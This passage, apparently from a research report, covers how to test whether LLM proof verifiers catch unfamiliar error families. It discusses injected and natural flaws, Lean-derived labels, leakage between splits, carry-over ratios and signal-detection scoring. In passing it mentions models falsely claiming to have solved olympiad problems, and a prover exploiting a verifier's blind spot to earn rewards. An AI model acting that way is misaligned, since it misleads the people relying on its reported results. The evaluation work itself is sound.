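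In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) target a particular grade instead of an error type. They wrote flaws into model solutions from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, choosing each flaw to lower the grade by a set number of points. This produced 48 solutions, so they also built an automatic version in which one model writes the flaws, criticises its own draft and revises it. Experts who regraded 50 of the automatic examples gave exactly the intended grade 67% of the time and came within one point 83% of the time. Targeting a grade is useful for controlling severity, but it doesn't determine the error family, since a flaw from any family could reduce a proof to 4 out of 7.

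### Collecting natural errors

An evaluator who relies on natural errors can't control how many fall into each family, and some families are small because provers rarely make that kind of mistake. At the rates Kong and colleagues found, collecting 200 circular arguments would take about 3,600 failed proofs, and collecting 200 misapplied theorems would take about 18,000. Someone with the right mathematical training would have to read all of them.

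The mix of errors also changes with the prover. Computational errors made up 11 of the 177 failures by the weaker model in that study, but only 1 of the 94 by GPT-5.5. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reports that human judges found flawed logic to be the most common problem in models' answers to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It also reports that DeepSeek-R1 made notably many algebra and arithmetic errors, while o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. Pooling failures from several provers therefore helps to fill more error families, but a verifier may then learn to recognise the prover that makes a certain mistake instead of the mistake itself.

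Models can sort errors into families more cheaply than people can, but someone needs to check that they assign the right family. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), a language model sorted failed proofs into more than ten types, including circular reasoning. Humans checked only whether each proof passed or failed, which gives little evidence that the types were right. Human evaluators in *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) examined the reasoning itself and found that circular arguments and generalising from a few examples were recurring patterns. These findings are useful for writing definitions, but the study was qualitative and does not give reliable rates.

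Student mistakes are another source. Yang and Li note that collecting them requires getting consent, removing personal details and having experts annotate the work, and that existing collections rarely record why an answer is wrong. Students may also fail differently from models. According to *Proof or Bluff?*, human contestants usually fail because they cannot find a solution, and they tend to know it, while the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Students' contest attempts would therefore supply many unfinished proofs but fewer of the confident false proofs that a verifier most needs to catch.

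A small set of naturally occurring errors is still worth collecting for testing. Li and colleagues had five experts label ChatGPT's solutions to MATH problems until they had 50 examples of each of their six error types. The experts agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79.

### Labels from a proof assistant

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use Lean to find natural errors. A Claude model receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step pairs a sentence of ordinary mathematics with a line of Lean code meant to do the same thing. The model never receives Lean's output, because it would then repair its mistakes. Lean checks the code in order. If every line passes, and a reviewing model confirms that the sentences match the code, all the sentences count as correct. Otherwise, the first failing step and everything after it count as incorrect. The verifier trains only on the sentences.

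This produced 10,634 proofs, 4,264 of them flawed, with 152,005 labelled steps and no human annotation. However, Lean can reject code even when the accompanying sentence is right. One proof correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but its code named the corresponding library result in a form that Lean did not accept.

To separate these encoding failures from mathematical errors, a second model used Lean's error message to sort each failure into one of ten classes. Six were for mathematical errors, such as unjustified assumptions and missing cases, and four were meant for problems with the code. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 judge 30 rejected steps from each of six classes, including the four encoding classes, without seeing the labels. It rated between 77% and 93% of the steps in the encoding classes as mathematically sound, so the researchers removed those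 classes from the dataset. The removed classes made up 35.8% of all failed attempts.

The cleaned data still contains many wrong labels. The audit covered the two largest mathematical classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds. Claude Opus 5 judged 13 of the 30 rejected steps audited in each class to be correct. If those judgments are right, over 40% of the steps labelled as errors in these classes are correct. A verifier trained on these labels may become stricter without getting better at finding flaws.

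One of the deleted classes was theorem misapplication, which is the same as the misapplied-lemma family. Deleting it was reasonable because Opus 5 had judged 26 of its 30 steps sound, but this also removed genuine misapplications. None of the ten classes covers circular arguments either. Lean would reject a step that assumes the proof's own conclusion, but the step would probably be classed as an unjustified assumption. An evaluator would have to sort the proofs again to hold out either family from this dataset.

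Even so, a proof verifier trained on the data outperformed one trained on PRM800K's human labels. Both verifiers started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and received the same number of training updates. Each benchmark below has its own accuracy measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Untrained baseline | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
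| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

The comparison does not show that Lean's labels are better than human ones. PRM800K contains short solutions to problems with a final answer, while LeanPRM contains proofs, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the text. They suspect that the loss on ProcessBench comes from a difference in convention, since a missing justification counts as an error in Lean even if the solution remains valid, but not in ProcessBench.

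Claude's own mistakes may cover too narrow a range, which is an especially important concern for a held-out test. If Claude rarely makes a certain kind of mistake, that error family will stay small no matter how many theorems Claude attempts.

### Four checks for every example

Each flawed example needs to contain a real error, whatever its source. Li and colleagues give an example that did not. The problem defined a ∗ b as aᵇ + b and asked for (1 ∗ 2) ∗ 3. The model was supposed to misquote an earlier result, but it correctly wrote that 1 ∗ 2 = 3 and that 3 ∗ 3 = 3³ + 3 = 30. Labelling this example "flawed" would teach a verifier to reject good reasoning.

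A checker told where the supposed error is has a much easier job than a verifier reading the whole proof. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, compared the two tasks using the same model. The model ranked a bad case above a good one 68% of the time when judging whole solutions and 90% of the time when judging specific proposed errors, where chance is 50%. To label training data from invalid solutions, they showed a model the reference answer and asked five times whether a proposed error was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. They kept the error only if at least three answers were yes. An evaluator can do the same with injected errors and also show the checker the original step.

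The example should also contain only one family of flaw. Li and colleagues try to ensure this in their instructions, which, for instance, require the writer of a calculation error to use the values in the problem and not invent facts. But the same instructions suggest computing 2πr when the problem asks for the area of a circle, which is closer to misapplying a result than to a slip. Wang and colleagues rank their categories and put an error that matches two of them in the higher one. This gives every example a single label, but it doesn't remove the second flaw. For a held-out test, it is safer to discard examples that match two categories.

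Everything after the flaw then has to follow from it. Suppose a writer changes the middle term of (x + 1/x)² from 2 to 4, but the next line still uses 2. The proof now contains a contradiction as well as a slip, and a verifier could catch the contradiction by comparing the two lines without doing any algebra. The writer can fix this by continuing the proof from the wrong value or by cutting the proof off at the flaw. If flawed proofs are cut off, the correct examples need cutting at similar points, or the verifier will learn to treat short proofs as flawed.

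Occasionally the original ending still works. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the writer miscopied 4x⁷ + x⁵ as 4x⁵ + x³ in a problem about x = −1. Odd powers of −1 are all −1, so the later steps needed no change.

The last check is that each flawed example has a correct version in the same style. If a model has edited only the flawed proofs, a verifier can separate them from the correct ones by style alone, because models leave strong traces in text they rewrite. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), a simple classifier based on short strings of characters identified the source of rewritten text with over 99% accuracy, provided it had trained on that type of rewriting.

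Suppose the editing model often uses the phrase "Observe carefully that". The evaluator trains a verifier on untouched correct proofs and proofs with injected slips, and holds out misapplied lemmas for testing. The table shows the key line from each of four proofs that |x + 1/x| is at least 2, and what happens if the verifier has only learned to reject the phrase.

| Proof | Key line | Mathematics | Verdict |
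|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched original | Since (x − 1/x)² ≥ 0, we get x² + 2 + 1/x² ≥ 4. | Correct | Accept |
| Injected slip | Observe carefully that (x + 1/x)² = x² + 4 + 1/x² > 4. | Flawed | Reject |
| Misapplied lemma, held out | Observe carefully that (x + 1/x)/2 ≥ √(x · 1/x) = 1. | Flawed for negative x | Reject |
| Matched correct version | Observe carefully that (x + 1/x)² = (x − 1/x)² + 4 ≥ 4. | Correct | Reject |

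If the test set contains 100 untouched originals and 100 misapplied lemmas, this verifier scores 100% on a family it has never seen. It scores 50% if matched correct versions replace the originals, because it rejects everything. Holding out a family doesn't prevent this problem, because the same editor wrote the flaws in the other families. Holding one out makes the problem worse, because the evaluator will mistake the high score for generalisation.

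To make a matched correct version, the evaluator gives the same model the same solution and a similar prompt, but asks it to rewrite the chosen step and what follows without changing the mathematics. Someone then has to check that the rewrite is still correct. The flawed and correct versions should also match in length. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) describes a verifier trained on 441 strings with errors and 441 correct strings with the same distribution of lengths. For circular arguments, the correct versions should include some proofs by contradiction, so that the word "suppose" doesn't reveal which proofs are flawed.

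Natural errors can also leak their labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed flawed proofs whose failing step contained words that gave away the error, such as "unjustified" or "invalid". This eliminated 55.2% of the flawed proofs from an earlier version of their pipeline, but only 2.3% from the version described above. The filter missed at least one such proof, which describes its failing step as "the weak point of this attempted construction". The source of a theorem was also a clue, because about 75% of the proofs from one collection of theorems were flawed, compared with 6% from another. A verifier could have done well by recognising the collection, so the researchers duplicated the rarer kind of proof within each collection until there were equal numbers of flawed and correct proofs.

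### Whether injected errors can replace natural ones

Injected errors can closely resemble natural ones and still fail to prepare a model for them. To teach models to notice and repair their own mistakes, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained three small models to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles in written steps. A fifth of the training examples contained one to four injected errors, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step.

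Wu and colleagues designed the injected errors to match natural ones. To test this, they took 100 multiplication attempts in which a model trained only on correct examples made a mistake, and generated 10,000 injected errors at the point of each mistake. The exact natural mistake appeared at least once among the injected errors in 95%, 96% and 99% of cases for the three models.

The training barely improved accuracy on multiplication, and raised it by about 10 points on Sudoku for two of the three models. The models had learned to catch injected errors but often missed natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 flagged 94% of injected errors and 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 flagged 83% of injected errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 flagged 78% of natural errors on multiplication but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of injected errors.

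A verifier only has to recognise errors, so the drop in recognition is more worrying here than the failures of correction. One likely reason for the drop is that a model's natural mistakes fall on calculations it finds hard, and it may get the same wrong answer if it repeats them, whereas an injector also puts errors into calculations the model can do easily. A verifier built on the same base model as the prover could have the same weakness, even if its training data covered every kind of mistake.

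Injected errors may still be useful for training verifiers. The models in this experiment had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and had to interrupt their own work immediately after a mistake, whereas a verifier reads a finished solution and is told to look for flaws. Wu and colleagues also measured the match between injected and natural errors only for multiplication, so the collapse on Sudoku may partly reflect a poorer match.

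There is some evidence in the other direction. Li and colleagues trained their detectors on injected errors and tested them on natural errors that experts had labelled. On context inconsistencies, their detector had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, of 0.526, compared with 0.394 for a PRM trained on human step labels. But the detector had far more training examples, so this result does not show that injected errors are as good as natural ones for training.

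A held-out test is hard to interpret if it changes both the error family and the source of the errors. If a verifier trains on injected errors from other families and then misses natural circular arguments, the cause may be the new family or the switch from injected to natural errors. The evaluator can tell these apart by also testing the verifier on natural errors from the families it trained on. If it misses those errors just as often, the poor result on circular arguments is little evidence about how it handles new families.

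## Making the splits and scoring them

A held-out test compares verifiers that differ only in their training data. With four error families of equal size, it takes six training runs plus an untrained baseline. The runs are simple to set up, but it is harder to keep every trace of the held-out family away from the verifier, and to score the results without mistaking a tendency to reject more for an ability to detect errors.

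### Six training runs and a baseline

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 flawed training proofs from each family, each with a matched correct version. The table gives the number of flawed proofs in each training set.

| Verifier | Slips | Unjustified steps | Circular arguments | Misapplied lemmas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All families | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
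| Without slips | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Without unjustified steps | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Without circular arguments | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Without misapplied lemmas | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Size-matched control | about 750 | about 750 | about 750 | about 750 | 3,000 |

When a flawed proof is removed from a training set, its matched correct version should be removed too. Otherwise the held-out runs would train on 3,000 flawed proofs and 4,000 correct ones, which could make those verifiers more lenient. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) applies the same rule to attack detection by holding out each family of attacks together with the harmless sessions from the same machines.

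All seven verifiers judge the same test proofs, which cover every error family and include correct proofs. They also share a base model, prompt and training settings.

When circular arguments are the held-out family, the gap between the baseline and the all-families run is the full benefit of training. The gap between the all-families run and the control is the loss from training on a quarter less data. The control and the run without circular arguments have equally large training sets, so the gap between them is the loss from leaving out that family. The gap between the baseline and the run without circular arguments is the gain from training on the other three families. An evaluator who skipped the control would attribute some of the loss from a smaller training set to the missing family.

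One control is enough here because the families are the same size. If there were 2,000 slips and 500 circular arguments, each family would need its own control.

Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, used a similar design to test detectors of web attacks. Each family was missing from training in one run and present in the others, so they could compare scores on the same attacks with and without that family in training. One family was path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files that are not meant to be public. ModernBERT, a fine-tuned language model, flagged 99.8% of these attacks when its training had included the family and 55.4% when it had not, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless requests in both cases. Evaluators of proof verifiers can make this comparison without extra training runs, but it doesn't replace the control, because each of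 the other runs leaves out a different family.

Scores on a held-out family can also vary by chance between training runs. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained ModernBERT ten times without path traversal attacks, with runs differing only in the random seed or in small hardware randomness. Every run flagged at least 98.4% of attacks from the families it was trained on, but the share of path traversal attacks flagged ranged from 50% to 81%. Conclusions based on a single run could have been very different depending on the run, and its results on familiar attacks would not have revealed the problem.

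The whole set of six runs therefore needs repeating, which makes 18 runs for three seeds and 30 for five. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) went further and repeated its entire study three times with new training settings, starting weights and data splits. The study trained image classifiers on some kinds of picture, such as photos and cartoons, and tested them on another, such as sketches.

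A baseline is hard to get for verifiers that have a scoring layer the base model lacks. Zheng and colleagues built a PRM by replacing a language model's word-prediction layer with one that outputs "correct" or "incorrect". Before training, the new layer gives meaningless scores, so using it as the baseline would make any training look good. The evaluator can instead ask the base model in words whether a proof is flawed, then divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Kisielewicz and colleagues scored a general language model this way. The comparison is cleaner if the trained verifier also answers in words.

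### Keeping the held-out family out

Information about the test can reach a verifier by several routes, and removing the labelled examples of one family closes only the most obvious.

The same theorem may appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose the training set contains a correct proof that |x + 1/x| ≥ 2 and the test set contains the circular one. The verifier could reject the circular proof because it differs from the correct one in its training data, without detecting the circularity. The evaluator can prevent this by assigning whole problems to training or test before anyone writes flawed proofs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz took the same precaution with a dataset of handwritten digits in which each domain has the digits rotated by a different angle. The usual version reuses the same 1,000 digits at every angle, which they regarded as a leak, so they gave each angle its own digits.

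Overlap between training data and published benchmarks is easy to miss. The solutions that Song and colleagues rewrote for PRMBench came from both the training and test portions of PRM800K, so a verifier trained on PRM800K may have seen the originals of the flawed solutions it has to judge. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves such verifiers out of its PRMBench comparison for this reason. To avoid a similar overlap, Zheng and colleagues deleted every PRM800K problem that also appears in ProcessBench before training their own PRM.

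The effect of the overlap depends on the material. When Goel and colleagues held out whole arithmetic problems, their detector's scores changed by at most 0.003 on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A strict test would hold out problems and error types at the same time.

Unlabelled examples of the held-out family are a bigger problem when the training data contains natural errors. At the rate Kong and colleagues found, 5,000 natural failures labelled only "flawed" would include about 280 circular arguments, and the run "without circular arguments" would train on all of them. An evaluator can have a model sort the failures, discard every suspicious one, and then check a random sample of the rest by hand. If the check finds no circular arguments in 300 proofs, the true rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to 50 in 5,000.

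Circular proofs may also be among the examples labelled "correct", which is likely if a program assigned the labels by checking only final answers. The verifier then learns to accept the flaw it will be tested on catching, and the result understates how well it would do without such examples. ProcessBench has expert labels for the location of errors but not for their type, because Zheng and colleagues considered classifying them by type intractable. An evaluator who wanted to train on it would have to classify the errors first.

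*High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (2026) describes a system that assigns malicious software to hacker groups, using a separate classifier for each group. Deleting one group's classifier did not hold that group out, because the other classifiers had trained on that group's software as examples to reject. The researchers had to retrain all of them without that software. If a verifier has a separate detector for each error family and the detectors share training data, the remaining detectors must likewise be retrained without the held-out family.

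Close relatives of the held-out family can also remain in the training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests a detector of malicious prompts by holding out either a single dataset or a whole category of attack. For openly harmful requests, a category with two very similar datasets, accuracy fell from 71.1% when one was held out to 44.6% when both were. Accuracy in the other two attack categories fell by about a percentage point or less. Accuracy on one dataset rose by 9.9 points when its relatives were also held out, so training on a related family does not always help.

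Descriptions of the held-out error family can leak it, just as examples can. Guo and colleagues' proof checker works through a list of named error types and counts a step as correct only if it finds none of them. The list omits calculation errors because a program can check those. A list like this leaks the held-out family if it includes it, as does any prompt that describes the family or demonstrates it with worked examples. If the held-out family is circular reasoning, giving the verifier a set of error types to choose from that includes "circular" also leaks it. For generative verifiers, the training data includes written checks, and the evaluator should search these too, since even a check of a correct proof might contain the sentence "The argument does not assume its conclusion".

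For PRMs that output a number, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best result on the grade-school part of ProcessBench. That is a sensible way to compare existing models, but in a held-out test, the tuning set would have to exclude the held-out family. Kisielewicz and colleagues excluded each held-out family from the data used for training, choosing thresholds and recalibration, the step that turns raw scores into probabilities.

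No split removes what the base model learned in pretraining. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, showed how much of a held-out result can come from pretraining. They took an image classifier pretrained on labelled photos and used the training domains to either retrain the whole network or adjust only its last layer. On held-out pictures of household and office objects, adjusting only the last layer gave higher accuracy than retraining the whole network (67.9% against 65.5%). On held-out sketches, which look little like the pretraining photos, it gave much lower accuracy (45.9% against 77.1%). Where the test resembled the pretraining data, most of the performance came from pretraining rather than from the training domains.

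The untrained baseline corrects for this only in part, because the base model may know more about circularity than it uses when asked to judge a proof. Training on slips and gaps could make it read more carefully and apply what it already knew. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, list this "pretraining leakage" among the limitations of their work on strong models trained by weak ones, since an ability that the pretraining text demonstrates may be artificially easy to bring out. For web attacks, Kisielewicz and colleagues could test models on exploits published after the models' release, but circular reasoning has no comparable publication date.

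### Why one family should stay sealed

Suppose an evaluator trains a verifier on data with no circular arguments and finds that it catches 35% of them. Changing the prompt and lowering the learning rate raises this to 45%, and a third change raises it to 52%. The training data never included circular arguments, but the evaluator kept the changes that happened to help with them, so 52% is not a fair estimate of how often the verifier would catch an unfamiliar flaw.

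Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept choosing settings on the test domain as a valid benchmark. When they report such results for comparison, they label them, allow only 20 evaluations on the test domain per method, and forbid using it to decide when to stop training. Yu and colleagues measured how much this practice inflates accuracy on four sets of held-out image domains. Choosing separate settings for each test domain raised average accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points. When one choice had to serve three test domains, the gain shrank by 35% to 79%. These effects are small, but only the training settings could be varied. Someone who also rewrites prompts and regenerates training data has many more ways to fit the test data.

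This mistake is common, even in careful papers. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) describes a system that sends each type of answer to the verifier that handles it best, and notes that this routing rule was derived from the same labelled answers used to evaluate it.

The evaluator can legitimately choose settings for the run that holds out circular arguments by using leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe. With circular arguments set aside, the evaluator holds out slips, unjustified steps and misapplied lemmas in turn, and picks the settings with the best average score on these three inner tests. The evaluator then trains on all three families with those settings and tests on circular arguments. The drawback is that every candidate setting needs three extra runs for each outer family.

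A less demanding safeguard is to seal one family for the whole project. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the true labels many times during development, but held out their largest model and about half of their language tasks throughout. With four error families, the evaluator picks one at random before any training and gives its test proofs to someone else. During development, the other three take turns as the held-out family, and the sealed one stays out of every training set. Once the final design is written down, the evaluator trains on the three development families and tests on the sealed one. The evaluator runs the size-matched control last because it requires training on the sealed family. If the result leads to more changes, the sealed family becomes part of the development set, and a later final test needs a new one.

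### Detection, ranking and location

The most useful single score is the detection rate at a fixed false-rejection rate. This is the share of flawed proofs that a verifier rejects when its threshold is set to reject a fixed share of correct ones, such as 10%.

The evaluator first needs a suspicion score for each proof. For a PRM, this can be the score of the worst step. For a generative verifier that outputs only yes or no, it can be the fraction of 20 attempts in which it rejects the proof. For each verifier, the evaluator then scores 500 correct proofs kept aside for this purpose and sets the threshold so that 50 of them score above it. This step uses no flawed proofs, so it can't leak information about the held-out family.

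A verifier may give many proofs the same score, so no threshold rejects exactly 10% of the correct proofs. Kisielewicz and colleagues break such ties with a fixed rule based on the text. The rejection rate on new correct proofs will also differ slightly from the target, and the evaluator should report the actual rate. Very low targets need many correct proofs. With a 1% target and 500 correct proofs, the threshold depends on only five of them. Kisielewicz and colleagues avoided this problem at a target of 0.1% by scoring 73,491 harmless requests instead of 10,000.

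The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed proof has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. If three flawed proofs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two correct ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the flawed proof scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

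AUROC is good for comparing rankings, but it includes performance at false-rejection rates too high to be acceptable. It can also be high when a detector fails badly. On path traversal, ModernBERT's main held-out runs had an average AUROC of 0.889, yet the recalibrated detector gave 56% of these attacks less than a 5% probability of being attacks.

Neither score reveals whether a verifier rejected a proof for the right reason. ProcessBench therefore asks for the earliest faulty step, or −1 if the solution is correct. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds exactly that step, and b is the share of correct solutions it accepts, then

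F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A verifier that accepts everything has a = 0 and one that rejects everything has b = 0, so both score zero.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *Beyond Accuracy*. They had language models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke exactly one of the customer's requirements. When the models rejected a bad recommendation, they named the broken requirement 98% of the time. The same check is worth running when a verifier rejects a circular proof, since it may have rejected the proof because of a harmless line of algebra.

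Errors are easier to locate in some families than in others. A slip happens on one line. In the circular proof of |x + 1/x| ≥ 2, the first line supposes the claim, which is not wrong in itself, and the last line wrongly treats the claim as proved. An evaluator should decide in advance to accept either line as the location. Even experts struggle to locate errors on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed on it, and discarded about 30%. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8%. Discarding disputed cases makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes the most subtle errors.

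### The carry-over ratio

The carry-over ratio expresses the held-out gain as a share of the gain from training on the family:

carry-over ratio = (held-out − baseline) / (size-matched control − baseline).

All three terms are detection rates on the same family at the same false-rejection rate. Suppose that, at 10% false rejection, the baseline catches 40% of circular arguments, the control 80% and the held-out run 60%. The ratio is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5, so training on the other families produced half the improvement that including circular arguments would have. A ratio of 1 means the verifier did not need the family in training, 0 means training on the other families did not improve its detection, and a negative ratio means that training made detection worse. Burns and colleagues use a measure of the same form, the "performance gap recovered", to compare a strong model trained on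 a weak model's labels with the same model trained on true labels.

The denominator should be the control's catch rate because the control is trained on as much data as the held-out run. If the all-families run caught 85% and its rate were used instead, the ratio would fall to 0.44, but part of that drop would come only from its larger training set.

For a detection rate p measured on n independent proofs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 200 flawed proofs and a rate of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 points. Errors in the baseline and the control add to the uncertainty in the ratio. If the three measurements are independent, the ratio's standard error is about 0.10, so a 95% interval around 0.5 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. This interval accounts only for the sampling of proofs, and variation between training seeds adds further uncertainty.

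The standard error of 3.5 points also assumes that the 200 proofs are unrelated. If they are four flawed proofs of each of 50 theorems, a verifier that can't follow a theorem may miss the errors in all four. In the extreme case where a verifier always judges all four correctly or all four incorrectly, the test gives only as much information as 50 unrelated proofs, and the standard error doubles to 6.9 points. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing language models, cites a finding that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling of the same item. Resampling whole theorems, each with all its proofs, accounts for this grouping when estimating the standard error. Using the same resampled theorems for all three verifiers also accounts for their having judged the same proofs.

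The ratio becomes unstable when training on a family brings little gain. Suppose the baseline already catches 76% of slips, the control 80% and the held-out run 78%. The ratio is again 0.5, but the numerator is now only two percentage points, or four proofs out of 200. The ratio would be 1.5 if the held-out run had caught slips in eight more proofs, and −0.5 if it had caught them in eight fewer. The standard error is about 0.9, so the ratio is almost uninformative. This case will become common as base models improve, because training will have less room to help.

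*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) uses the plain difference as its main measure because a similar ratio becomes undefined as its denominator approaches zero. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026), the denominator created most of an apparent effect. Two results had ratios of 0.368 and 0.221, but their accuracies were 20.8% and 19.2%. An evaluator should therefore report the three detection rates beside every carry-over ratio, and give only the differences when the control's gain is less than about three times its standard error.

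### The strictness trap

Suppose a verifier rejects 40% of circular arguments and 10% of correct proofs before training. After training on the other error families, it rejects 60% of circular arguments and 30% of correct proofs. The verifier now rejects more of both and may have become worse at telling them apart, so the higher detection rate alone doesn't show that it has generalised.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these possibilities. It treats the suspicion scores of correct and flawed proofs as two overlapping bell curves, with the verifier rejecting everything above a threshold. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The criterion c gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a lower c means a stricter verifier.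 *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, in which H is the detection rate, F the false-rejection rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F), and c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)).

Before training, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.03. After training, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.30) is −0.52, so d′ is about 0.78.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
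|---|---|---|
| Circular arguments rejected | 40% | 60% |
| Correct proofs rejected | 10% | 30% |
| Average accuracy on the two groups | 65% | 65% |
| F1 of the two accuracies | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| d′ | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| c | 0.77 | 0.14 |

The F1 score rises, average accuracy doesn't change, and d′ falls. If the bell-curve model holds, the original verifier could have caught about 69% of circular arguments just by lowering its threshold until it rejected 30% of correct proofs. The trained verifier, with its threshold set back to 10% false rejection, would catch only about 31%. If the 60% in the earlier example had come at 30% false rejection, the corrected carry-over ratio would be about −0.23 instead of 0.5.

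With 200 circular arguments and 200 correct proofs, the fall of 0.25 in d′ has a standard error of about 0.2, so it could be due to chance. The evaluator could conclude that there is no sign that training improved the verifier, but not that training made it worse.

Published verifiers differ widely in strictness. Song and colleagues report that one PRM, ReasonEval-7B, caught 21.2% of flawed steps and accepted 95.5% of correct ones, while Skywork-7B caught 79.7% of flawed steps but accepted only 30.1% of correct ones. ReasonEval-7B separates flawed steps from correct ones better despite catching fewer, with a d′ of 0.90 against about 0.31 for Skywork-7B. Strictness can also change with no change in skill. In the restaurant experiment, Chen and colleagues attached increasingly detailed accounts of how the recommendation had been checked. The reviewing models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations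 throughout, but the most sensitive one went from rejecting 58% of good recommendations to rejecting 96%.

The formula for d′ assumes that the scores of correct and flawed proofs follow bell curves of the same width. If scores vary more for flawed proofs, moving the threshold changes the calculated d′ even though the verifier is no better or worse. It is safer to compare detection at the same false-rejection rate when a verifier gives usable scores, and d′ is best kept for verifiers that output only yes or no. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% make d′ infinite, so analysts usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before calculating the rates.

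Sampling settings should also stay fixed. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran 168,000 trials on three language models and found that temperature, which controls how random their output is, affected both sensitivity and the criterion.

### What four families can establish

Suppose the full set of runs, at 10% false rejection, produced these invented results:

| Held-out family | Baseline | Size-matched control | Held-out run | Carry-over ratio |
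|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 50% | 90% | 86% | 0.9 |
| Misapplied lemmas | 40% | 80% | 72% | 0.8 |
| Unjustified steps | 30% | 70% | 58% | 0.7 |
| Circular arguments | 45% | 85% | 49% | 0.1 |

The mean ratio is about 0.63, but the four ratios vary too much to conclude that verifier training carries over about 63% of its benefit to unfamiliar errors. Their standard deviation is 0.36, so the standard error of the mean is 0.36/√4, or 0.18. For four values, a 95% interval based on the t distribution extends 3.18 standard errors each way, from about 0.05 to 1.20. That range includes everything from almost no carry-over to more than complete carry-over.

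Testing more proofs would barely narrow this interval, because most of the spread comes from real differences between families. Only adding families that differ from one another would help. If the evaluator split slips into wrong signs, wrong units and wrong sums, each with a ratio of 0.9, there would be six families with a mean of 0.72 and an interval from 0.39 to 1.04. The result would look better and more certain without any new evidence.

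Even the wide interval understates the uncertainty, because it treats the four families as a random sample of all possible errors. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that leave-one-domain-out selection similarly assumes that the training and test domains come from a common distribution of domains. No one has a list of all possible reasoning errors to sample from, so evaluators choose families that they can name and supply with examples, and these are probably the ones that base models know best. The four ratios also aren't independent, because they use the same baseline and control, and any two held-out runs share two of their three training families. The interval is a reason to distrust the mean, but it can't be used to predict performance on the next unknown flaw.

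Any report should give the score for the worst family alongside the mean. A mean of 0.63 describes none of the four families well, and it doesn't show that the verifier hardly improved on circular arguments. ModernBERT came within two points of the best detector on four of seven attack families, but its weakness on path traversal would have been much harder to see in an average. The worst family matters most when the verifier supplies rewards, because a proof writer can learn to exploit the verifier's weakness there.

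The lowest ratio and the lowest detection rate may belong to different families, so the evaluator should report both. The ratio bears on whether detection generalises, while the detection rate shows how often the verifier would miss such errors in use. The lowest of several noisy results tends to fall below its true value. If four families all had a true detection rate of 60% and a standard error of 3.5 points, the worst would score about 56% on average. Testing the same verifiers on a fresh set of proofs from the worst family would show how much of its low score was due to chance.

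## How well verifiers catch each family when none is held out

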